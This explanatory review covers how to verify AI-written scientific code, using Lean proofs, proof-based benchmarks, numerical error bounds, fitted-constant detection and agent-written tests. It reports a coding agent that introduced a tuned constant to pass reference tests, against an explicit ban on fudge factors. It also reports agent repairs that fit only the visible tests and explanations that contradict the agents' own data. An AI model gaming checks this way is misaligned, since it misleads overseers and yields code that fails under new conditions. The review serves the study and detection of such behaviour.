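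The proofs establish that the algorithm gives the right answer for every formula and stays within the bound for every n, but not that it is useful in practice or that a particular Python implementation is correct. Other researchers have since found simpler proofs, including one described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). These are easier for people to follow and, as separate proofs, provide further evidence for the theorem.

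Testing is even less able to establish a lower bound, because a lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. Benchmarking more programs might reveal a faster method, but it can't show that none exists. The exponent of matrix multiplication, for example, is the smallest ω for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a method that needs n^(2.25+ε) operations for any ε > 0, with a Lean proof. In November OpenAI proved that no method can have a smaller exponent, so ω is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

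### How a specification and a proof replace the oracle

A *formal specification* is a mathematical statement of what a program must do. For a program that sorts numbers, it has two parts: the output must be in order, and it must be a permutation of the input, with every value appearing the same number of times. In Lean, the statement for a program called `mySort` and any list `xs` is

`List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (mySort xs) ∧ List.Perm (mySort xs) xs`

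Each half excludes programs that the other half would accept:

| Output for the input [3, 1, 3] | In order | Permutation of the input |
|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes |

With only the first half, a program that always returns an empty list could be proved correct, and with only the second, so could one that returns its input unchanged. The second half has to count how often each value appears because a rule requiring only that the same values appear would let the program drop duplicates, as in the [1, 3] row.

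The agent then submits a program and a proof that it meets the specification. Suppose it chooses insertion sort, which sorts everything after the first value and then inserts that value in the right place. The proof works by induction on the length of the list:

1. An empty list is already sorted, so the program is correct for length 0.
2. Assume that the program is correct for every list of length n. Given n + 1 values, it correctly sorts the last n and inserts the first.
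3. Inserting a value before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none, keeps the list in order. It also adds exactly one value and removes none.
4. The program is therefore correct for length n + 1, and so for every length.

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. It doesn't need stored answers or runs of the program on sample lists. The evaluator must also confirm that the proof contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and no extra axioms, because an agent could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove.

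No algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification. A proof checker avoids this limit because it only has to check the proof it receives. However, a correct program fails if the agent cannot find a proof. In test-oracle terms, the checker is sound with respect to the specification but not complete.

The sorting specification also places no limit on running time. A program that tried every ordering until it found a sorted one would satisfy it, even though 20 different values have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. To prove a time bound, the agent needs a second statement about how many steps the program takes on a defined model of a computer, which is why the choice of machine mattered in the ETH proofs.

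### When the specification is wrong

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a project that introduces mathematicians to Lean, gives an example of a faulty specification. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, which includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

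Anyone who tried to prove the statement would quickly discover that mistake. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. About 290 of the papers in OpenAI's large October release came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

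Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof, so it cannot show that the written argument is correct. This matters to someone who wants to trust the written proof, but a benchmark usually needs only a valid proof of a formal statement that matches the task.

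Somebody still has to read that statement, which is practical when the statement is much shorter than the code. In schildep's *verified-3d-mesh-intersection*, a verified program for intersecting three-dimensional shapes, the specification has 93 lines and the AI-written code has more than 1,000. The ratio is not always so favorable. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

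Evaluators can reduce this work by building on definitions that experts have already reviewed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a comparison program confirmed that the statement the company's agents proved in Lean matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The kernel, which checks the proof, can also contain mistakes. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which can let the checker accept a false statement. Running an important proof through a second, separately written checker reduces that risk.

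### Benchmarks that require proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should include tasks whose solutions come with a proof of correctness. They point to a repeating pattern in which models reach high scores on a new benchmark, researchers find wrong solutions that passed, and somebody adds more tests. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, an early benchmark of short Python functions, about a third of the solutions that had passed failed the expanded tests. Those tests are also finite, so wrong solutions can still pass. Training models to pass such tests may also teach them to write code that passes without being correct.

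One of their cases comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A derangement is a reordering that leaves no item in its original place. SymPy's function for generating derangements of a list had a bug that the library's tests did not catch. It compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given [1, 0], it accepted the unchanged list as a derangement because [1, 0] differs from the sorted copy, [0, 1], in both places.

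Amrollahi and colleagues' specification requires every list the function accepts to differ from the input in every position. A function that rejects every list would also satisfy it, just as an empty list would satisfy a sorting specification that only required order. They left the specification incomplete deliberately, because they only wanted to separate the faulty code from the repaired code. A benchmark that asked an agent to write the function would also need to specify which lists the function must accept. This was one of six cases they chose from about twenty attempts, so the cases show that such specifications are possible but not how often they work.

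*VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can produce verified code from start to finish. Given a Python program, the agent must write a Lean version, theorems about it and proofs of those theorems. The quality of the theorems matters as much as the proofs. In one sample task from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* launch page, the Python function adds two whole numbers, and a test checks that 1 and 2 give 3. A theorem that restates this test would be easy to prove, but it would allow the function to return anything for other inputs. Proving that the output equals a + b for all whole numbers a and b would rule out every function except addition.

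Amrollahi and colleagues tested two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, on *VeriBench* and a similar benchmark, *VERINA*. The version of *VeriBench* they used had 153 tasks, including 55 adapted from HumanEval, 41 introductory exercises, 32 functions from Python's standard library and 12 security tasks. They asked the models to write new programs from the specifications. If a program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if that failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong.

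| Outcome | *VERINA*, Opus 4.6 | *VERINA*, GPT-5.1 | *VeriBench*, Opus 4.6 | *VeriBench*, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable program | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, and proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, and proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, with no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Total | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |

The experiment found no wrong program that had passed the tests. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, and they present the result as a measure of missing evidence, not of bad code. Requiring proof could also reject many correct programs. In the table, Opus 4.6 had 60 programs that passed the *VeriBench* tests but proved only one correct. If all 60 were correct, a benchmark that accepted only proved programs would have rejected 59 of them. Reporting the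 test score and the proof score separately would be more informative.

These proof rates are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Each model call was limited to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), which leaves little room for a long proof. The agents that later proved Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion tokens. The language also makes a large difference. In Bursuc and colleagues' *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models succeeded on 27 percent of the Lean tasks and 82 percent of those in Dafny, a language whose automatic solver fills in many proof steps. The tasks differed between languages, so language may not account for the whole gap.

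When agents write their own specifications, designers need a way to stop them from choosing weak ones. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent's specification to match a hidden one, and then requires a program that provably satisfies the specification. This works only if a trusted specification already exists. Even when an algorithm is new, its task may already have one, as sorting and matrix multiplication do.

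### Proving a numerical program correct

A proof about real numbers does not automatically cover a program that rounds. In double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. To verify numerical code fully, a proof has to bound the rounding error as well as the discretisation error.

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011), in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, did this for a C program that simulates waves in one dimension, such as the movement of a string. The program divides the string into points a distance Δx apart and time into steps of Δt. It calculates the next position of each point from its last two positions and those of its neighbors:

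pᵢᵏ⁺¹ = 2pᵢᵏ − pᵢᵏ⁻¹ + a(pᵢ₊₁ᵏ − 2pᵢᵏ + pᵢ₋₁ᵏ), with a = (cΔt/Δx)²

Here p is the displacement, i numbers the points, k numbers the time steps, and c is the wave speed. Boldo and colleagues wrote specifications into the C code as annotations, and the tool Frama-C turned them into mathematical statements to prove. Automatic provers, including Gappa, which specializes in rounding, proved some of these statements. The researchers proved others in Coq, a proof system similar to Lean.

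They had to prove that the program never reads outside its arrays and that its loops correctly compute the formula above. A textbook proof about the formula would not reveal a loop that stopped one point too early.

They also proved that the discretisation error shrinks with the squares of Δx and Δt, under conditions that include a limit on the time step. A convergence test measures this rate on a few grids and one problem at a time, whereas the proof covers every grid and every sufficiently smooth solution that meets the conditions.

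**Rounding error.** Suppose each step adds a rounding error of at most δ. The obvious approach is to assume that errors always add up in the worst way. For a between 0 and 1, the bound then grows by a factor of about 2.4 per step and exceeds 10³⁸⁰ · δ after 1,000 steps, which makes it useless. But the formula subtracts earlier values, so much of the error cancels. A single error spreads to neighboring points, and its total effect after l steps is (l + 1)δ, provided that none of the coefficients describing the spread is negative. Adding up the errors from every step gives at most

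δ(k + 1)(k + 2)/2

After 1,000 steps, the accumulated rounding error is at most about 500,000 · δ, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ if δ is 10⁻¹⁴. Proving that the coefficients are never negative was difficult enough that the team thanked three other researchers for their help with it in a later account, *Trusting Computations* (2012).

Such a proof can require a lot of knowledge about the particular method. Here, the team had to use a property of the wave formula that a general-purpose checker would not supply. The result also depends on the compiler. If it merges multiplications and additions, as it did in Liu and colleagues' flow solver, the rounding changes and the proof has to allow for that.

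Even this proof does not show that the wave equation describes a real string. The simplest version of the equation leaves out friction, so a plucked string vibrates forever, and a verified program will reproduce that behavior. Only measurements can show whether the equation is accurate enough for a given use. A benchmark can therefore rely on proof when the task is to solve a stated equation, but it also needs data when the task is to make a good prediction.

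### The cost of a proof

Proofs take much less work to write with AI, but people still have to make sure that the statements are right. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how a cryptography company used Claude to formalize a research paper. The formalization took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times. Most of their work went into definitions and theorem statements, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds.

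Large proofs can also take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic's agents finished the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks, but it ran to 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most benchmark tasks would need far less. For their SWE-Bench examples, which come from real Python bugs, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean formalizations with a median of 28 lines. A designer writes each specification once and can use it for every model, so the work per evaluation falls as more models are tested. But their examples cover only single faults, and they note that programs with many files, changing data or several processes running at once remain an open problem.

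Designers can reduce the work by asking for a proof only of the claim that tests cannot settle. For example, if an agent discovers a faster algorithm for a problem whose answers are easy to check, the designer can require a proof of how its running time grows and run an output checker on the code's results. This doesn't guarantee correct results on untested inputs, but it avoids a line-by-line proof of the code.

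## Finding code that gives right numbers by a wrong method

Most scientific code comes without a proof, so testers judge it by its output. A program can pass for the wrong reason, for example because someone adjusted a constant until the numbers matched. It may then give wrong results under conditions the tests didn't cover, and scientists usually write programs to get results for new conditions.

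### A constant with no place in the theory

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes one such case. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised the coding agent Claude Code while it rebuilt a cosmology program, CLASS-PT, in a form that lets a computer calculate derivatives automatically. The new program, CLAX-PT, has about 2,100 lines and took 57 sessions over 12 working days. The goal was to match the output of CLASS-PT, the trusted reference, to within about 1 percent.

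Both programs predict how galaxies cluster. They output power spectra, which give the strength of clustering at each scale k (a larger k means a smaller distance). Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, which produces small wiggles in the spectrum. Matter has since moved, blurring that distance and damping the wiggles.

Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion toward or away from us. Clustering therefore looks different along the line of sight than across it. Six of the nine spectra that CLAX-PT calculates describe this dependence on direction.

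After 24 sessions, the three simpler spectra matched the reference, but the other six were off by 8 to 86 percent. The agent spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each change improved one spectrum and made another worse. The real problem was the design, which assumed that the wiggles are damped equally in all directions. In fact, the strength of the damping depends on μ, the cosine of the angle to the line of sight:

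Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²

Here f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and the two σ² terms depend on the size of the large-scale motions. Σ² equals σ_v² across the line of sight, where μ is 0, and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it, where μ is 1. At the redshift of the published accuracy tests, f is about 0.7, so Σ² is nearly three times as large along the line of sight as across it, a difference the old design could not reproduce with any choice of coefficients.

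Nguyen asked the agent in general terms to reconsider the design, but the agent kept it. Nguyen then told it that the damping depends on direction, and the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, computing the spectrum at a series of angles and averaging the results. Seven of the nine spectra now passed, and the other two were off by 1 to 2 percent.

The agent traced the remaining error to the formula for the simplest part of the spectrum, to which the program later adds correction terms:

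P(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_wiggle(k)

The exponential damps the wiggles. *GGI Lectures on Large-Scale Structure Perturbation Theory (Effective Field Theory)* (2026) explains that the factor 1 + Σ²k² is needed because the correction terms already contain some of the damping. If x = Σ²k² is small, e^(−x)(1 + x) is 1 plus terms in x² and higher, so the damping proportional to x comes only from the correction terms and is counted once.

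The agent inserted an adjustable constant α, in effect changing the factor to 1 + αx. It tried values between 0 and 1 and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1 percent. But the theory requires α to be 1. Because e^(−x)(1 + αx) is approximately 1 − (1 − α)x, any smaller value counts some of the damping twice. At 0.27, the part proportional to x is 1.73 times what it should be. Nguyen had banned "fudge factors" in the written rules from the start, but the agent treated α as a free parameter of an existing formula and committed the change.

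Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the derivation, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it came from neither. In a separate check, setting α to 0 pushed the errors in the three simpler spectra above 1 percent. Nguyen concluded that α was compensating for a structural fault. The formula still used the same damping in every direction, although the rest of the calculation no longer did. The faulty version lasted 50 minutes, until a three-line change moved the damping inside the loop over angles. All nine spectra then passed without α.

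Nguyen's account is inconsistent about which safeguards worked. The abstract lists testing at varied parameter values among the practices critical for catching what the reference tests missed, but in the body Nguyen writes that such tests had been running from the beginning and did not catch α. The case therefore supports asking where a constant comes from and probing its value. The argument for varying parameters is still sound, since there is no reason to expect a constant fitted to one set of conditions to suit another. However, Nguyen doesn't report how large an error α = 0.27 would cause in a different cosmology, so it may have been too small for those tests to detect.

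This is also a single project, reported by the person who supervised it. Nguyen had to rely partly on memory to establish who proposed each fix, and the session transcripts no longer exist. The agent did resolve ten of the 15 recorded problems alone, usually by comparing intermediate values with the reference. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a related project to rebuild CLASS, the program that CLASS-PT extends, in which the agent tested its code at only one set of parameters for a while.

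### Correct results with wrong explanations

An agent that analyses data can make a similar mistake in its explanation of the result. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a simulation of a light sensor buried in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. Eulig uses the term "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" for a run in which the reported result is supported by the agent's own data but the explanation contradicts that data or claims more than the agent tested.

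This happened in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6. For eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models, the count is four in the conference abstract of *Position* but three in the full paper. The full paper excludes a run whose result was also wrong. In that run, the agent claimed that its measure separated the particles almost completely, but the measure did little better than chance.

In three of the four Claude cases, the agent measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's time span. At 10 metres, the average was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons, but the muon burst is actually sharper. The share of photons arriving within one nanosecond of the first photon was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

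The agents' measure was misleading because it also depends on when the last photon arrives. If five photons arrive at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the time span ends at 1 nanosecond and contains two of them. If one more arrives at 40 nanoseconds, the first quarter ends at 10 nanoseconds and contains five of the six, although the initial burst has not changed. Electron events had about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include late ones. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only a few photons, the measure was 0.51 for both.

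Eulig proposes checking the agent's explanation under new conditions. The tester works out from the explanation which particle should have the larger value in a setting the agent did not cite as support, then runs the simulation there. For example, one Gemini run explained why photons from electrons should be more spread out in time than those from muons at every distance. This was true at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.7 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.7 for muons, but at 20 metres the order was reversed, with 9.1 for electrons and 10.3 for muons.

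This check flagged four of the seven cases. To catch the other three, Eulig needed a second check that calculated a measure already known to work, which a tester can't do for a real discovery. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven cases does not show how well the checks would work on new runs.

The check can also flag a correct explanation if there is too little data. At 25 metres, each event had only about four photons, and even the reliable one-nanosecond measure was reversed in 11 of 26 simulations of 50 events each. One of the four flagged cases relied on a reversal at 25 metres that disappeared when Eulig combined several simulations. The agent was wrong to call its measure robust on so little data, but the reversal didn't refute its explanation. A tester therefore needs enough events to tell a real reversal from noise. Passing the check is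 weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a wrong explanation can make the same prediction.

### Repairs that fit only the visible tests

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 119 tasks built from 98 scientific code repositories. In each task, the agent has to repair or extend a program and can see some of the tests. The hidden tests, which are central to the benchmark, change details such as the size of the data, the boundary conditions or the order of the inputs. In one chemistry task, renumbering the atoms must not change the symmetry that the program calculates for a molecule.

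The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, averaged 96.6 percent on the visible tests and 75.1 percent on the hidden tests. A task counts as solved only if all its hidden tests pass, and the agent solved 47.9 percent of tasks.

Xu and colleagues classified 639 failures by eight agents into four types. The smallest type, with 98 failures, consists of misguided searches and surface-level repairs, which remove the visible symptom without tracing its cause. Opus 5 had only two of these, while each of the other agents had between 12 and 15. In another 153 failures, the repair handled the observed case but did not apply the same principle to others. Together, these two types make up 39 percent of the failures. The rest came from misunderstood science or incomplete repairs. If some hidden tests reject correct code, as Hu and colleagues found in *SciCode*, all of these counts are too high.

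Giving agents more scientific background did not reliably help. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 91 tasks with and without material such as equations and expert guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 tasks with the material and 33 without it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 with it and 15 without it. Differences this small could be due to chance.

### Tests that expose a fitted constant

A pendulum shows which checks can detect a fitted constant. For small swings, its period is 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the strength of gravity. Larger swings take longer, and a pendulum released from 30 degrees has a period 1.74 percent longer than the formula gives. Suppose a program ignores the size of the swing and multiplies every result by 1.0174, a constant tuned at 30 degrees:

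| Check | Error in the period |
|---|---|
| Change the length, release from 30° | None |
| Change the gravity, release from 30° | None |
| Release from 60° | 5.2% too short |
| Release from 1° | 1.7% too long |
| Set the constant to 1, release from 30° | 1.7% too short |

A thousand tests with different lengths and strengths of gravity would not reveal the fault. A constant can absorb the effect of anything that stays the same throughout the tests, so the tester should list every input and setting and vary each one. For CLAX-PT, these include the redshift as well as the properties of the universe. Some tests should change several inputs together, because a fault may appear only in certain combinations. The tests should also cover more conditions than the code has adjustable constants, because code with five constants can often match five results exactly, whatever its method.

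Besides testing extreme inputs, such as very small swings, a tester can set the constants in the code to limiting values. Nguyen recommends doing this automatically before accepting any change that introduces a tuned constant. However, a larger error at α = 0 does not prove that α is illegitimate, because removing a necessary term from a correct program also makes its results worse. Setting α to the value the theory requires is more informative. With α = 1, two of the nine spectra fail again, so there is still a fault elsewhere. The repaired program passes at that value.

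The tester should also look at the size of the errors, not just which tests pass. The three simpler spectra had matched the reference before the agent added α, so α = 0.27 probably made them less accurate while keeping them within the 1 percent limit. A change that improves some outputs and worsens others deserves a closer look, as does a long period without progress. Nguyen suggests having a person review the work after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have revealed the design problem more than 20 sessions earlier.

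Testing intermediate quantities can locate a fault directly. In CLAX-PT, Σ² along the line of sight should be (1 + f)² times its value perpendicular to the line of sight. The agent's formula made the two values equal, which one comparison would have shown. But a benchmark can fairly require this comparison only if every acceptable method calculates Σ². When the agent may choose its method, the tester can ask for more detailed output that any method can provide, such as the spectrum at individual angles, because errors can cancel in averages over angles.

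Finally, the tester should hold out some conditions and not tell the agent whether its code passed them until the work is finished. An agent that can submit repeatedly and see the results could tune a constant to the held-out tests too. In a project like CLAX-PT, the agent can run the reference program, so hiding the stored answers achieves little, but the tester can still keep the choice of conditions secret. The held-out conditions should be well outside the visible ones. The faulty pendulum program would pass a held-out test at 31 degrees, which is too close to the visible conditions, with an error of about 0.1 percent.

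### Inspecting the code

All these checks run the program, but α was also visible in the code. The simplest way to inspect the code is to require a list of every constant and its source, whether a derivation, a measurement or a declared fit to data. The agent answered correctly when Nguyen asked about α, so the question is worth asking routinely.

For some kinds of code, software can work out which equations a program solves. In MOOSE, an engineering simulation package, users list components, each representing one term of an equation or a boundary condition. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, wrote a tool that reconstructs the equations from this list, compares them with the intended ones and calculates a score between 0 and 1. They tested it on 220 simulation tasks.

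When models fixed their simulations using only error messages, 39 to 40 percent of the tasks ended with a simulation that ran but scored below 0.85, the researchers' threshold for following the intended physics. Feedback about mismatched equations reduced that share to between 28 and 31 percent. Many failures may have remained partly because the feedback compared the code with the model's own reading of the task, so a model that misread the task got no warning. The feedback tool does not check whether the grid is fine enough, and it can miss wrong coefficients. It depends on a table of known components, so it can't be applied directly to ordinary Python code.

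For ordinary code, benchmark designers have tried to compare the steps of the algorithm. The 100 tasks in the benchmark that Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, built require a model to reproduce an algorithm from a paper on language processing. The execution score is the share of tasks on which the code gives the reference results for all test cases. A separate "reasoning graph" score is meant to show whether the model understood the algorithm:

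1. The model adds a comment to each step of its code.
2. A program links two steps if one uses a variable that the other set.
3. GPT-4o matches the steps of the reference solution to the model's steps by their comments.
4. The score adds up the weights of the matched steps and links, with more weight for steps that have more complex code.

The two scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 3.7, with tools for searching the paper and the repository, scored 0.79 on the reasoning graph and 0.39 on execution. Without the tools it scored 0.74 and 0.07. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models understand the algorithms but have trouble implementing them. These models are now old. The gap may also have arisen because each model was given the paper's description of the algorithm and could paraphrase it in its comments, whatever the code did.

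The reasoning-graph score would also have missed α, because it depends on how much of the reference solution appears in the model's code and doesn't penalize extra steps. Each task also has only one reference graph, so a valid algorithm with different steps would lose points. The score is better for showing where a reproduction went wrong than for deciding whether it is acceptable.

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether models can find places where published code does not follow its paper. It includes 92 real mismatches from bug reports and reproduction studies, and 543 more created by a model. In one real example, the paper describes multiplying and shifting a signal by two learned numbers, but the code first forces both numbers to lie between 0 and 1. *SCICOQA* does not count ordinary bugs or trivial details, such as adding a tiny number to avoid division by zero.

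The best of the 22 models found 46.7 percent of the real mismatches between paper and code. Models had particular difficulty when the paper left out something important that was in the code, such as an undeclared fitted constant. If a model finds no mismatches, that is therefore weak evidence that there are none, although newer models may do better.

### How often a model reviewer rejects correct code

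A reviewer that finds most faults is of little use if it also objects to most correct programs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how often a reviewer did each on answers to *SciCode* steps. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed answers written by Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 81 had failed the benchmark's tests and 150 had passed. It saw the task and the code but not the tests. It read each answer eight times, and an answer counted as flagged if any reading reported a serious problem.

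The reviewer flagged 87.7 percent of the defective answers and 68.7 percent of the correct ones. It objected to some correct code for not solving the whole problem, although the answer was supposed to cover only one step. Dong then left the code unchanged but rewrote the task description to name the step's function as the deliverable, place the description of the whole problem at the end, labelled as context, and tell the reviewer not to expect the functions from earlier steps.

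| Reviewer and task description | Defective answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, whole problem, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one step, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one step, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one step, eight readings | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The new description nearly halved the false alarms, but the reviewer also flagged fewer defective answers. The second drop is less certain because the defective answers come from only 30 problems. Dong changed several parts of the description together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own code, it barely distinguished defective answers from correct ones.

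Even with the better description, most flags would be false alarms when most of the code is correct. If 10 of 100 answers are defective, eight readings would flag about 7 of them along with 32 of the 90 correct ones, so only 18 percent of the flags would point to a defective answer. With one reading, 26 percent would. A flag is therefore enough reason to investigate the code but not to fail it.

Some of these labels are wrong because *SciCode*'s tests have many defects. The labels also depend only on output, so if a program got the right numbers by a wrong method, Dong's study would count it as correct and count a justified objection to it as a false alarm. The study therefore measures how well a reviewer predicts test results, but not how well it would detect something like α. Dong read 20 of the reviewer's flags on code labelled correct and found that some pointed to real differences between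 the code and the task, and others to contradictions in the benchmark.

In a second experiment, Dong had the reviewer check 74 small reports of results with no planted faults. It flagged 12. Dong read each flag and found that eight correctly identified mistakes in how the reports had been built. Anyone measuring a reviewer's false alarms should therefore read the flags before counting them.

### When to require a particular method

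A benchmark can fairly require a method if the task names it. If the task asks only for a result, requiring the reference program's steps can cause a better program to fail. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) describes a newer calculation of the kind that CLASS-PT performs. When it separates the smooth part of the spectrum from the wiggles, it leaves about a tenth as much wiggle in the smooth part as CLASS-PT does. Its results agree very well with CLASS-PT's only after an adjustment for differences in how the two programs treat the damping. A tester who insisted on CLASS-PT's exact treatment could reject the newer program because it is more accurate.

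Banning all fitted constants would also go too far. The newer calculation smooths the spectrum with a formula containing several numerically optimized constants, such as 0.45. These affect only how the program divides the spectrum into a smooth part and wiggles. The program defines the wiggles as whatever remains after removing the smooth part, so the two always add up to the original. The same theory also has free parameters that scientists fit to observations, each representing a specific physical effect. The constant α had no such role, and the agent had fitted it to the reference output meant for testing the code.

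How much the method matters also depends on how people will use the program. Nguyen accepts output tests for programs that predict protein structures, because the aim is to match measured structures, not to follow a particular theory. Eulig also considers output tests sufficient when the program will be used only under the conditions it was tested under. Neither exception covers a program meant to make predictions for a universe with different properties.

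If a reviewer suspects that a method is wrong but the task didn't specify which method to use, the tester should run the program under conditions where the suspected fault would change the output. A wrong result justifies failing the code. If the result is right, the tester should not fail the code just because its method is unfamiliar, but can ask for a derivation before anyone relies on it outside the tested range.

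## Tests that AI agents write for their own code

An agent working on scientific code usually can't see the tests that determine its score, so it writes its own. It uses them to find bugs, to choose among versions of a program, and to decide when the work is finished. These tests need expected outputs, which the agent often derives from the same understanding of the task that it used to write the code.

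Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the work done on a gas as it expands from volume V₁ to V₂ at constant pressure p. An expanding gas pushes its surroundings away, so the work done on it is negative:

W = −p(V₂ − V₁)

The agent leaves out the minus sign, so its program calculates the work done by the gas instead of the work done on it. The agent then writes a test in which the gas expands from 0.01 to 0.03 cubic metres at a pressure of 100,000 pascals. The program returns 2,000 joules, which matches the test's expected value, so the test passes even though the correct answer is −2,000 joules.

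More tests of this kind would also pass. So would several property checks, because the wrong formula, like the correct one, gives twice the work at twice the pressure, zero when the volume stays the same, and the opposite sign when V₁ and V₂ are swapped. A check based on conservation of energy could find the error. If the gas is helium, it absorbs 5,000 joules of heat during this expansion and its internal energy rises by 3,000 joules, so the work done on it must be −2,000 joules.

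That check works if the agent only misremembered the formula. If it misread the task as asking for the work done by the gas, it will probably repeat the misreading when it sets up the energy balance, and the check will pass. Someone who reads the task afresh is more likely to notice the mistake.

### How well models write tests for numerical code

Engineers use the finite element method to calculate how solid objects deform. It divides an object into small pieces, approximates the movement within each piece, and combines the pieces into one large system of equations. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) used finite element problems to measure how well 15 models write code and, separately, how well they write tests.

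The benchmark, FEM-Bench, has 17 tasks, such as calculating how a thin plate bends or how a structure vibrates. Some tasks are versions of the same problem with different amounts of helper code, so there are 11 distinct problems. Each model attempted each task five times in both parts of the study, without running any code. A program counted as correct if its output matched the reference solution's on every input in a fixed set.

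For the testing part, each model received descriptions of the tests it had to write but did not see the reference solution. A test counted as good only if it accepted the reference solution and rejected every faulty version the researchers had prepared for it. Requiring both rules out tests that accept everything or reject everything. *Joint test success* is the share of good tests in each attempt, averaged over attempts and tasks.

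| Model | Correct programs | Joint test success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Of the 15 models, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, but only about half of its tests were good. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, and GPT-5.6 Luna came third in testing although it got little more than half of its programs right. A designer therefore can't assume that the model that writes the best code will also write the best tests.

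Scores vary widely between tasks. None of Fable's tests for the three plate-bending tasks were good, while 65 to 75 percent of Astra's were. For a three-dimensional vibration problem, Fable scored 0 percent on the version with helper code and 100 percent on the version without it. Both versions require the same calculation, so the score seems to depend heavily on which tests a task requires and which faults the researchers planted. Because there are only 11 distinct problems, Fable's average is only a rough guide to how well it writes tests in general.

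Some models wrote good tests for programs they could not write. GPT-5.6 Luna failed all five attempts at the vibration problem without helper code, yet every test it wrote for that task was good. Another task requires the formulas of the Specht element, a triangular piece of a plate. Five models got perfect scores for the tests they wrote for it, but none of them produced a correct program. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with factoring, but the planted faults may also have been unusually easy to detect.

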